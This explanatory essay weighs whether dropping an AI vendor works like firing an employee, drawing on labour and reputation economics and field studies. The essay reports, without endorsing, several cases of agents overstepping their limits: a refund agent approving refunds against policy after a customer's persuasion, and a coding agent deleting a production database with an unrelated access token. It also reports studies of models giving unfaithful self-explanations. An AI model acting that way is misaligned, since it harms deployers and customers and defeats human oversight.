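# Accountability for AI agent errors: why the threat of firing does not carry over cleanly to AI vendors

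## What firing an employee achieves, and who stands behind an AI agent

Accountability for AI agent errors concerns who bears the cost and who must put things right when an agent acting for a company makes a mistake. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing refunds or editing databases, instead of only answering in text. Companies increasingly give agents work that employees used to do. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) cites an IBM report in which 55% of organisations were developing or deploying an operating model that relies on agents. An employer can fire an employee who keeps making mistakes, and people commonly assume this threat keeps employees careful. When an agent makes the mistake, the employer can complain to the vendor, claim under the contract, sue, or buy from someone else.

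Suppose a retailer gets 1,000 refund requests a week and its clerk gets 2 in every 100 wrong, or 20 a week. Ten of these errors are payments that the retailer's policy forbids, which cost the retailer money, and ten are refusals of refunds that shoppers should have had, which cost the shoppers money. If the retailer replaces the clerk with an AI agent that has the same error rate, there are still 20 errors a week and each does the same damage, but the retailer and the shoppers have different options for responding than they had with the clerk.

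Something close to this has happened. The Korean news outlet Digital Today reports that an IBM executive described a customer service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. *Preventing agentic AI drift* (Amla, 2026) describes what looks like the same case in more detail. A customer talked the agent into a refund and then posted a glowing review, after which the agent granted refunds more freely. Neither account names the company, and Amla's employer, Kyndryl, sells consulting to companies that use agents, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

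### The firing argument

The firing argument treats the clerk and the agent as alike. It claims that an employer can trust people with a task because it can fire them for errors, and that it can trust AI likewise because it can drop the vendor. "Vendor" covers two kinds of company. A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a language model and sells access to it. An application vendor builds a product, such as a refund agent, on a model that it usually buys from a provider. The retailer is the deployer: it puts the agent to work and answers to its own customers for the results. Written out, the argument has five premises:

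1. An employer can fire a clerk who keeps making errors, and losing the job costs the clerk something.
2. Clerks therefore take more care than they otherwise would, and the worst of them do not stay.
3. This is a large part of why an employer can trust clerks with refunds.
4. A deployer can drop a vendor whose agent keeps making errors, and losing the customer costs the vendor something.
5. The vendor can respond to that cost by making the agent err less.

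So the retailer can trust the agent for the reason it trusted the clerk.

Economists have modelled and tested the claims about clerks, and we can accept them for now. Extending them to vendors requires more than the list states. A clerk who misreads a receipt might lose the job over it, and could have read the receipt again. The clerk has skin in the game, meaning that the loss falls on someone whose own care affects the outcome. With the agent, the model produces the error, the application vendor may lose a subscription, engineers at the model provider can retrain the model, and the retailer's supervisor gets the phone call. For the argument to hold, the retailer's displeasure must pass through the vendor to the model provider's engineers and still be strong enough to change something.

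### Four jobs that firing does

The threat of firing deters carelessness. A clerk who expects trouble over a wrong refund checks the receipt. An AI agent has no income to lose, and a pending cancellation does not change how it processes the next request. GRC Report, a publication on corporate governance and risk, states that a company cannot discipline an agent or hold it liable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that people around an agent often considered its owner the responsible party, but the agent did not consistently behave as if it were accountable to that owner. If the threat of cancellation deters anyone, it deters the people at the vendor who decide, perhaps months earlier, how much testing to pay for. The vendor also has less at stake, since it would lose one account among many while the clerk would lose a whole income.

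Firing also removes a poor performer, and this is where dropping the vendor comes closest to firing, because the agent stops issuing refunds. But if the retailer moves to another application vendor whose product runs on the same model, some of the problems carry over. An employer can send a clerk home without a special clause, whereas stopping an agent quickly may depend on the contract. *Contracts for AI agent development and implementation* (2025), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes "kill-switch" rights as one of several emerging terms. These rights let a customer suspend a misbehaving agent at once, even if the vendor disagrees.

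Firing an employee warns other people. Colleagues notice the dismissal, and the next employer may ask for a reference. When a retailer quietly lets its subscription to an AI agent lapse, other retailers learn nothing from it, and copies of the agent keep working elsewhere as before. Word gets out after a disaster, but few people will post about an agent that gets 2 refunds in 100 wrong.

The power to fire also gives the injured party someone who must answer. *Responsibility and automated decision making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA, describes a loan applicant who can ask a financial adviser for reasons, dispute them, and then appeal to a supervisor or regulator. A shopper can do much the same with a clerk, who has reason to take the complaint seriously because the supervisor might. With the agent, only the retailer can drop the vendor, and the 10 wrongful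 refusals saved the retailer money and did it no direct harm.

### The chain behind the agent

A retailer that wanted to punish someone for an AI agent's error would first have to work out who was responsible. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) describe a supply chain of model developers, application developers and users, and argue that one can no longer treat an AI product as something a single company controls.

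An accident at PocketOS, a software platform for car rental companies, shows how one error can have causes at several links in the chain. In April 2026 PocketOS was using a coding agent from Cursor, an application vendor, that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Aquino's account, the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from an unrelated file, and Railway's interface carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The command erased the production database and its backups within nine seconds, and the rental companies lost their reservation records. The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that PocketOS had been running the best model on sale, with explicit safety rules, much as the vendors advise. Crane could change the model, the coding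 tool or the host, but changing only one would leave the other causes in place.

One solution is the downstream principle set out in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), under which whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it and acting on it. However bad the model's response, responsibility then lies with the agent software that carries it out, and by extension with the company that deployed the agent. Contract terms often shift responsibility the same way. So do regulators, according to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of practitioners, who found it hard to maintain human oversight of every agent. The rule is reasonable in that the retailer chose to let the agent pay out money and can revoke that power. But it also makes the retailer responsible for a model it does not control. Percy and d'Avila Garcez point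 out that providers revise their models without announcing schedules in advance, and only weakly understand the new limitations.

Responsibility can also be unclear within the company that deploys the agent. James Cook, an IBM consultant whom Aquino interviewed, gives the example of an HR agent that explains the parental leave policy, calculates an employee's eligibility and files the request. If it gets something wrong, the person responsible might be in HR, IT or compliance, or might be whoever runs the leave process. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) quotes another consultant, Guy Pearce, as saying that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". GRC Report proposes naming a human owner for every agent. This would make clear who should handle the shopper's complaint, and would also give the company someone to blame.

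### Where blame lands

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming this "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, which included two pilots who had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, stalled the plane. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' confusion and typically reported only deep in the story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

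Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the press reported the accidents.

The refund agent's supervisor is in a position closer to that of the pilots. On paper, the supervisor can reverse any of the agent's 1,000 decisions a week, but the 20 wrong ones look much like the 980 correct ones. Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare finding errors in polished AI output to looking for discoloured pixels in a photo, and object to making a person responsible who has no real power to intervene. Supervisors may also check less carefully. Aquino reports a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers were less likely to review a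 document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it. For programmers, ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* predicts that the model providers will say they never intended unsupervised use, managers will say they were only there to lead, and the engineer will be blamed.

An experiment with mock jurors gives this one programmer's forecast some support. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans short cases of harm involving AI, including one in which a business lost its data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again.

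Suppose a juror first put 10% of the blame on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. An employer answers for an employee's whole share, so if the AI counted as the company's employee, the company would end up with 55%. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because a juror who merely scales up the three remaining shares also moves some blame to the victim. In 26 of 95 verdicts, more blame moved to the victim or the user than such scaling would explain. The verdicts come from only 74 people, and the two measures give very different rates. Still, on either measure, some jurors moved blame towards the user or the victim, who correspond roughly to the supervisor and the shopper in the refund case.

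Blame can also disappear altogether, through what the economist Dan Davies calls an accountability sink. The publisher's description of his book, which appears in Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), defines this as a system that hands decisions to a complex rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. 250bpm's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a couple who agree to do the dishes in alternate weeks. One falls ill, and the dishes pile up because the other feels no responsibility outside their own week. Davies also proposes a law, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. When a shopper writes to the service desk and hears that the system has applied the policy, the person replying cannot change the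 decision and so cannot be accountable for it. The 20 weekly errors can therefore leave 10 shoppers with nobody to answer them and, at the same time, get a supervisor in trouble over the 10 overpayments.

### The IBM slide and the case for correction

Arguments of this kind often come with a picture of a typed page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course, with the words "A computer can never be held accountable" and the conclusion that no computer should ever make a management decision. Willison (2025) collected what is known about its origin in *A computer can never be held accountable*. A Twitter user appears to have been the first to post the image, in February 2017, and later said that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times and found no copy, so the 1979 date rests on one person's word. IBM's own website nevertheless prints the line above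 Bonderud's article and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979".

Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, thinks the slogan is basically wrong, whoever wrote it. Masley reads it as a claim that nobody can socially punish a computer, and agrees with that claim, but replies that punishment is only a clumsy means to better behaviour. People have stronger means with software, because they can record everything it does, alter it or replace it outright, all of which would be monstrous to do to a human being. Masley's main example is Waymo, the self-driving car company, after one of its cars killed a cat in San Francisco. Masley estimates that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. Many of those drivers leave without being identified, while a Waymo car has the company's name on its side.

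This argument is strong when applied to refunds. The retailer can log every decision, look for a pattern, and run last month's requests through a corrected agent before letting it deal with shoppers. Nobody can do that with a clerk, and firing one clerk does not tell the retailer how well the next will do. But Waymo develops the driving software, runs the cars and takes the bad press, whereas the retailer depends on another company for its agent's model. The retailer can rewrite the agent's instructions or cap the sums it pays out, but retraining the underlying model is up to the model provider, and Morgan Lewis treats a vendor's duty to pause or retrain a model as something for the customer to write into the contract. The shopper can't do any of these things. Masley shows that somebody can correct the agent, but not whether they have enough reason to do it for this retailer, which is what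 the firing argument was supposed to settle.

Retraining is also less exact than Masley's comparison with neurosurgery suggests. According to *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability for language models, engineers cannot locate and patch a model's errors as they would an ordinary bug. They can often make an error less common without identifying its cause. Outsiders can see that a clerk has gone, but they mostly have to take a vendor's word that a model has improved.

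Another objection, from a reader's comment under Masley's essay, is that a human driver's account of an accident may be partly reconstructed but comes from thinking that took place, while a model's account may have no connection to the computation behind the error. Several experiments support this. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models guessed writers' ages and explained their guesses after being given the correct answers. The model that described its own stereotyping most fluently also relied on stereotypes the most. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves are consistent but fit other models about as well. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), changing the wording changed models' reports of their internal state, even though the state itself stayed the same.

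*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations do help, on average, to predict what a model will do, although some misled every predictor in the test. That average gain is more useful to a vendor checking thousands of cases than to a shopper who wants to know why the agent refused one refund. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends that policymakers set aside agents' self-reports and rely on records that the surrounding infrastructure captures at the time. Such records could show which receipt the agent read and which rule it retrieved before the refusal. The retailer or the vendor would hold these records, so the shopper would have to request a copy.

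## Models and field studies of the threat of dismissal

The first three premises of the firing argument are that employees are worse off if they lose their jobs, that they therefore take more care and the worst of them do not stay, and that this is a large part of why an employer can trust them. Economists have worked out when the first two should hold and have tested them on factory workers, bank staff and teachers. The results mostly support the argument about effort, but they are much less informative about honest mistakes, which are most of what a retailer worries about when it lets an AI agent handle refunds.

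### The no-shirking condition

The standard model comes from Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. A worker either makes the normal effort or shirks. The employer cannot watch everyone all the time, so it catches only some of the shirkers, and it fires those it catches. In slightly simplified notation, the worker makes the effort if

*q* × *J* ≥ *e*

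Here *e* is the cost of the effort to the worker over a year, expressed in money. The rate at which the employer catches a shirker is *q*, so a value of 0.5 means once every two years on average. *J* is the value of keeping the job, meaning how much better off the worker is with it than without it, counting future pay as well as present pay. It works out as

*J* = (*w* − *e* − *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *r*)

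The numerator is what the worker gains from a year in work, which is the wage *w* minus the cost of effort and the unemployment benefit *s*. The denominator measures how quickly that advantage fades, and is the sum of the rate *a* at which unemployed people find jobs, the rate *b* at which people leave jobs for unrelated reasons such as moving house, and the rate *r* at which the worker discounts the future.

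In an example with invented figures, a refund clerk would pay $2,000 a year to avoid the nuisance of checking every receipt properly, and the retailer takes two years on average to catch a clerk who skips the checks. Checking is then worthwhile for the clerk only if the job is worth at least $4,000 more to them than unemployment. Suppose the unemployment benefit is $20,000 a year, a new job takes three months to find (*a* = 4), one clerk in five leaves each year anyway (*b* = 0.2), and *r* is 0.05. At a wage of $39,000, *J* is 17,000 divided by 4.25, or $4,000. If the retailer pays any less, the clerk does better by skipping the checks.

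| Situation | Lowest wage at which the clerk takes care |
|---|---|
| As described above | $39,000 |
| The retailer catches a careless clerk once every four years | $56,000 |
| A new job takes one month to find | $71,000 |
| A new job takes six months to find | $31,000 |

A clerk who can walk into a similar job next month has almost nothing to fear from dismissal, and Shapiro and Stiglitz show that the threat of dismissal can never deter shirking under full employment. They use this to explain unemployment. Each firm tries to pay above the going rate so that its workers have something to lose. When every firm does this, the advantage disappears, but firms also hire fewer people at the higher wage. The resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly again, and a spell in a worse job would have the same effect. They expect this to matter most in lower-paid and lower-skilled work.

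They also ask why employers don't take a deposit from each worker and keep it if the worker shirks. Many workers could not afford one. The more basic problem is that the employer would have a reason to falsely accuse honest workers and keep the money, and outsiders could rarely tell who was right. Concern for its reputation might stop an employer from doing this, but job applicants often know little about how it has treated past workers.

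The model fits refund work imperfectly because it assumes that the employer fires only people who shirked, so a careful worker never loses the job over a mistake. Real clerks make errors even when they are careful. Suppose a careful clerk gets 2 refunds in 100 wrong and a careless one gets 3 in 100 wrong. Each month the supervisor checks 50 of each clerk's decisions and fires anyone with four or more errors. Over a year, the careless clerk has about a 54% chance of losing the job, and the careful clerk has about a 19% chance. The threat encourages care only through the gap between those figures. The careful clerk's risk of being fired also makes the job worth less to them, which weakens the threat further. Checking more decisions would better separate the two clerks but take more of the supervisor's time.

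### Career concerns

Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are equally able, so dismissal carries no stigma. The next employer concludes only that the previous one paid too little to make effort worthwhile. Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), instead assumes that nobody knows at first how able a worker is and that employers learn it from results.

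In Holmström's model, a worker's result in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They subtract the effort they expect from someone in that position and treat the rest as evidence of ability. Because employers compete for able workers, the next period's wage follows their latest estimate of ability. Working as hard as employers expect does not inflate that estimate, but slackening lowers it and reduces later pay. Workers therefore have a reason to keep up their effort even if their contracts include no bonuses and employers fire no one.

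How much one month's work counts depends on how noisy the results are and how much employers already know. Suppose the variance of luck is three times the variance of ability. After *n* months, employers' estimate of ability gives each month's result a weight of 1/(*n* + 3) and the rest to their initial belief. The first month moves the estimate by 1/4 of any surprise, the thirteenth by 1/16, and the sixty-first by 1/64. So the incentive is strong for newcomers and fades as their record grows, unless ability keeps changing and employers have to keep learning. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected several mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

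This incentive can affect people whose current employer would never fire them, but it depends on other employers seeing their results. A surgeon's or fund manager's record may be partly public, whereas a refund clerk's error rate is kept in one retailer's files, and a reference may not mention it.

### Selection

Dismissal can improve a workforce even if nobody tries harder. Suppose a retailer has 100 clerks, all doing their best. Half get 1 refund in 100 wrong and half get 3 wrong, so the average is 2. If the retailer replaces the weaker half with new hires who are like the original group, the average falls to 1.5. Replacing only ten of the weaker clerks lowers it to 1.9.

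Economists call this selection. It works even if the clerks feel no fear and make no calculations, and it reduces honest errors as well as those caused by laziness. But the retailer has to identify the weaker clerks correctly and find better ones. If the new hires all got 3 in 100 wrong, the firing would not reduce errors.

When work improves after an employer gains the power to fire, the cause could be deterrence, selection or both, and only some studies can tell them apart. The difference matters for the firing argument because deterrence works only if someone fears dismissal and can take more care, while selection requires only a better replacement.

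### Pay, probation and absence

The no-shirking condition implies that people whose jobs pay well by local standards should misbehave less. Peter Cappelli and Keith Chauvin tested this in *An Interplant Test of the Efficiency Wage Hypothesis* (1991), using data from many plants of one large American manufacturer. A union contract kept wages similar across the plants, so workers earned a large premium over local wages in some towns and a small one in others. Plants with larger premiums dismissed fewer workers for disciplinary reasons. Comparing plants within one company removes many differences in rules and type of work, but the number of dismissals also depends on how strict the local managers are. A plant that pays well for its area can also choose from more applicants, so hiring better workers may explain part of the pattern.

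Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn describe a cleaner test at a large Italian bank in *Absenteeism and employment protection* (2004). New staff there spent about three months on probation, when the bank could fire them at will. After that, Italian law gave them some of the strongest protection against dismissal in the developed world. The study followed 858 people hired between January 1993 and February 1995, week by week, through their first year. They missed 0.68% of working time through illness during probation and 1.50% afterwards. Over a 240-day working year, those rates equal about one and a half and three and a half days off.

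The study compares the same people before and after, so selection cannot explain the rise. Adjusting for the season, the branch and the general passage of time made almost no difference. Ichino and Riphahn also point out in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* that absence jumped suddenly. The rise should have been smooth if new staff had gradually been learning what their colleagues got away with, or if career concerns had been fading. According to the journal abstract, the increase was clearest among men.

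Two other comparisons also suggest that workers miss more days when they are harder to dismiss, though other explanations are harder to rule out. German public employees became almost impossible to dismiss once they had 15 years' service and had turned 40. After adjusting for age, health, education and type of job, Ichino and Riphahn estimate that these protected employees missed about 5.8% of their working days, against 4.2% in the private sector. In Italy, firms with more than 15 employees faced much higher costs for unjustified dismissals, and their workers missed 2.7% of their days, against 1.6% in smaller firms. Large firms differ from small ones in other ways that a survey may not capture.

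Shirking may not explain all of the extra absence after probation. Some new staff at the bank may have come to work ill during probation, or put off an operation until it was over. Ichino and Riphahn raise the first possibility and add that sick people may infect colleagues. They also caution that good attendance is easier to keep up for three months than for a whole career. So the bank study is strong evidence that the threat of dismissal changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that it makes people do better work.

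Absence does affect output. *Worker Absence and Productivity*, a study of teachers, found that having a temporary substitute for a day reduced productivity about as much as replacing an average teacher with one at the 10th to 20th percentile. However, a teacher can attend every day and still teach badly.

In 2004, Chicago's school district and teachers' union agreed that principals could dismiss teachers with under five years' experience for any reason, without the usual hearing. Jacob (2013), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*, estimates that the change reduced teachers' annual absences by roughly 10% and the incidence of frequent absence by 25%. Most of the effect came from selection, meaning changes in who was teaching. Jacob found only modest signs that teachers who stayed responded to the incentive. A principal looking only at the attendance figures might well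 have credited fear of dismissal instead.

### Teacher evaluation in Washington DC

*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) is the most relevant field study for the quality of work. In 2009 the public schools in Washington DC introduced IMPACT, which scored each teacher yearly from 100 to 400. For most teachers, three quarters of the score came from classroom observations. A teacher who scored below 175 was dismissed immediately. A teacher who scored from 175 to 249 was rated "minimally effective" and would be dismissed after a second such rating in a row. At 250, a teacher was rated "effective" and faced no threat of dismissal.

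A teacher who scores 249 is probably much like one who scores 250, but only the first is under threat of dismissal. Dee and Wyckoff used this to estimate the threat's effect from 4,178 yearly observations of teachers. Their method, called regression discontinuity, measures any jump in later outcomes at the cut-off, after allowing for the gradual rise in those outcomes with the score.

After the first year of ratings, the threat of dismissal had no clear effect on teachers' later performance, and the drop in the number who stayed was too small to distinguish from chance. After the second year, threatened teachers were about 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, compared with a normal rate of about 20%. Those who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the following year than they otherwise would have. This gain was 0.27 of a standard deviation, enough to move a teacher from about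 the 10th percentile to the 15th, and about half of what a new teacher typically gains in three years.

The difference probably arose because teachers did not fully believe the threat at first. In the first year, 85 of the 436 teachers with low ratings in the sample appealed successfully, but in the second year only 3 of 303 ratings changed. The rules stayed the same, but in the summer of 2011, just before the year in which scores improved, teachers saw the district dismiss colleagues for two low ratings in a row for the first time.

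It is less certain how much of the 12.6 points reflects better teaching. The teachers who stayed may have been those who privately expected to improve, although Dee and Wyckoff doubt that teachers could have known this. Principals knew which teachers were at risk and might have scored them generously. Visiting experts did two of the usual five observations, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The What Works Clearinghouse (WWC, 2014), a US government service that reviews education research, decided that the working paper did not meet its standards because it lacked information needed to check whether the groups were comparable after some teachers had left. This objection is serious because the threat itself caused teachers to leave.

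Later work nevertheless found similar results. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable* describes how the district raised its standards for lower-performing teachers. The University of Virginia's Batten School reports that under the later system, teachers threatened with dismissal were about 11 percentage points less likely to return and that those who stayed improved.

Selection also helped pupils directly. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) found that when low-rated teachers left and the district replaced them, pupils' achievement rose by 0.14 of a standard deviation in reading and 0.21 in mathematics. When teachers whom the district had not sanctioned left, achievement typically fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. The benefit of turnover therefore depended on which teachers left and whether better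 ones were available to replace them.

The prospect of a permanent pay rise also seemed to improve teachers' scores in Washington. Teachers who scored just above 350 could earn the rise by scoring above 350 again, and their next scores were about 10.9 points higher than those of teachers just below the line. This estimate was less stable than the one for teachers threatened with dismissal, and it shrank when Dee and Wyckoff looked only at scores close to the cut-off. They also review several trials of ordinary bonuses, most of which had no detectable effect. In one trial near Chicago, bonuses of up to $8,000 improved results only when the experimenters framed them as a loss. Dismissal is also a loss, which might help explain why teachers responded to the threat of it.

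### Honest errors and the incentive to hide them

None of these studies counted mistakes. Workers largely choose whether to be absent, and most of the misconduct that leads to disciplinary dismissal is also a choice, but a clerk who misreads the date on a receipt does so unintentionally. More care would prevent some of these errors, but not all. In the earlier example, the threat of dismissal can reduce a clerk's error rate from 3 refunds in 100 to 2. With 1,000 requests a week, the retailer still has 20 errors, made by a clerk who is already taking as much care as the job reasonably allows.

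Getting below that requires a better clerk or a better way of working. The Washington teachers had access to coaches, and the threat may have worked partly by getting teachers to use them. Dee and Wyckoff also cite Taylor and Tyler's study of Cincinnati, where teacher evaluation had largely informal consequences. Pupils of evaluated teachers gained 0.10 of a standard deviation more than pupils of teachers who were not evaluated. Rigorous feedback can apparently improve work even when there is little threat.

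The threat of dismissal can also make mistakes harder to find. Suppose the clerk notices, a minute after approving it, that a $60 refund was wrong. Telling the supervisor would let the retailer stop the payment, but would add one percentage point to the clerk's chance of dismissal. Because the job is worth $4,000 more than unemployment, reporting the error would cost the clerk $40 on average and bring the clerk no benefit. Making the job more valuable doesn't help, because it strengthens the reason to hide an error in the same proportion as the reason to avoid one. The retailer could punish concealment more heavily than the error, but it would first have to discover the concealment.

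Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals with survey results on how well each team worked. Units with better leadership and closer working relationships had higher recorded error rates, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, interviewed and observed the staff and judged how openly each unit discussed mistakes. The more open units also had more recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that nurses in the other units were probably hiding mistakes for fear of blame.

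The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them, so it cannot prove that the open units were safer. It does show the danger of judging people by errors they help to report. A hospital that fired the nurses with the worst records might have removed its most honest staff, and it would have taught the rest to report fewer errors. Either effect would have lowered the recorded error rate.

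Aviation rules reflect this lesson. Since 1976, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. If the aviation regulator finds out about a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided that the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has a clean recent record. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

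NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System separately from the regulator that punishes pilots, so that pilots' reports of their own errors do not go straight to that regulator. Because filing is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often pilots err. Air travel also became safer for many other reasons over the same decades, so the improvement cannot be credited to the system alone. But an industry with a great deal to lose from error decided that it learned more by forgiving honest mistakes than by punishing them. Pilots can still lose their licences for recklessness, so the system limits the threat of punishment to conduct that the threat can plausibly prevent.

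These findings support the first two premises of the firing argument fairly well, but the third is too strong. People who can lose their jobs turn up more often and probably work harder, and dismissal can replace weak performers with better ones. But these effects don't account for all the trust an employer places in a clerk. Some of it rests on training and checking, and some on the clerk's willingness to admit mistakes, which the threat of dismissal can undermine.

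### What the mechanism needs

Selection can work if an employer can tell good performers from bad ones and has better people to hire. Making someone careful through fear of dismissal requires more than that.

1. One identifiable person has to do the work and bear the loss. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the worker who saves effort by shirking is also the worker who loses the job. If five clerks shared a login and the retailer could not tell whose refund was wrong, each would save all of the effort by skipping the checks and bear only part of the risk.

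2. The loss has to be large for that person compared with the cost of taking care. For the refund clerk it had to be at least $4,000, or twice the yearly cost of checking receipts, and it would have to be larger still if the retailer caught careless clerks less often. The person must also believe that the employer will act, as the first year in Washington suggests.

3. The employer has to observe the work well enough to distinguish carelessness from bad luck. This is easy with attendance and much harder with errors that careful people also make. It is hardest when the employer depends on the worker to report them.

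4. A record has to follow the worker to the next employer. Dismissal can still hurt without one if new jobs are scarce, as in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model. But where new jobs are easy to find, a worker with no record can leave the consequences behind, and career concerns have no force unless other employers can see past results.

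## Economic models of a vendor's reputation

The last two premises of the firing argument are that a vendor loses something when a customer drops it, and that the vendor can respond by making its agent err less. They do not establish how large the loss must be for the vendor to do so. Economists studied this question long before language models existed, to explain why firms sell good products to customers who cannot judge them in advance. Their answer is a fairly simple condition, and its implications for an AI vendor depend mostly on the numbers used.

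### When a firm has reason to keep its quality up

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider a firm whose customers learn the quality of a product only after paying for it, and cannot enforce the firm's promises in court. All they can do is stop buying. The firm can therefore cut its costs, go on charging the full price, and lose its customers once they find out. In a slightly more general form than theirs, the firm has reason not to do this if

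*s* ≤ *q* × *f* × *m* / *r*

Here *s* is what the firm saves by skimping for a year, *q* is the chance that customers notice, *f* is the share of customers who then leave, *m* is the firm's yearly profit from all its customers, and *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future. A profit of *m* every year from next year onwards is worth *m*/*r* today. If those customers leave for good, the firm loses *f* × *m*/*r*. Since this happens with probability *q*, the expected loss is *q* × *f* × *m*/*r*.

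Suppose a vendor makes $20 million a year from its refund agent and discounts the future at 10%. Losing all of that profit for good would cost it $200 million in today's money. How large a saving it would turn down depends on its customers:

| Chance that customers notice | Share who then leave | Largest yearly saving the vendor would turn down |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $200 million |
| 20% | 100% | $40 million |
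| 100% | 10% | $20 million |
| 20% | 10% | $4 million |

Klein and Leffler assume the conditions in the first row. In their model, customers tell one another about a bad product at no cost, so everyone knows before the next purchase, and a firm they drop cannot return under a new name. Even then, the firm skimps if *m* is zero. Under perfect competition the price just covers costs, so a firm that gets caught has nothing to lose. Customers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality. Good quality therefore requires a price above cost, for much the same reason that the clerk in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model needs a wage that makes the job worth keeping. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because people trusted them with precious metals.

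Price competition among AI vendors therefore lowers prices for customers but also leaves each vendor with less to lose. If rivals force the vendor to cut its price until it makes only $5 million a year, the limit in the last row of the table falls from $4 million to $1 million. But a vendor that reports losses may still have plenty to lose, because money it has already spent on something with no other use doesn't count in this calculation. Suppose a model provider spent $1 billion training a model and now earns $300 million a year above the cost of running it. Its accounts may show a loss for years, yet it would still lose $300 million a year if its customers left.

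Rasmusen and Perri point out that a high price reassures buyers only if they know it leaves the seller a large enough profit, so they have to know the seller's costs. A retailer that pays $1 for each refund decision usually has little idea how much of that the vendor spends on computing.

### Whether customers notice

A retailer will notice within days if an agent gets 20 refunds in 100 wrong, but it will struggle to tell whether the agent gets 2 or 3 in 100 wrong, even though 3 means 50% more errors.

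Suppose the retailer wants to compare two vendors whose true error rates are 2% and 3%. By the usual statistical standards, it accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding one that exists. The number of cases it needs from each vendor is then roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates and the factor 7.85 follows from the two standards. This gives 7.85 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 cases per vendor. If the retailer splits its 1,000 weekly requests between the vendors, the trial takes nearly eight weeks, and somebody has to work out the right answer to more than 7,600 requests. If the supervisor instead checks 50 decisions a month, as with the clerks, it takes more than six years per vendor. The vendor will have replaced the model many times by then.

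The smaller the difference between two vendors' error rates, the more cases it takes to detect. Telling a 2% error rate from a 20% one takes about 44 cases per vendor. If one agent makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 decisions and another makes it twice, telling them apart takes about 235,000 cases per vendor. PocketOS could easily tell that an agent had deleted its database, but one deletion could not show whether that agent was more dangerous than its competitors.

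A retailer that checks 600 decisions from each vendor has about a one in five chance of correctly identifying the worse one, so a *q* of 0.2 is not especially pessimistic. The retailer would also blame a vendor that was just as good as its rival about 2.5% of the time. As with the clerks, only the difference between these two chances gives a vendor a reason to take care.

Klerman (2018), in *Reputational Economies of Scale*, adds imperfect detection to Klein and Leffler's model. The result is the condition above with *f* equal to 1, and it also covers a firm that keeps skimping until it is caught, provided the saving is a fixed amount per unit sold. Klerman acknowledges that the model leaves out bad luck, so a customer who gets one bad product knows the firm has skimped. A retailer that finds one wrong refund, however, learns almost nothing about how much testing the vendor paid for.

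### What a lost customer tells the vendor

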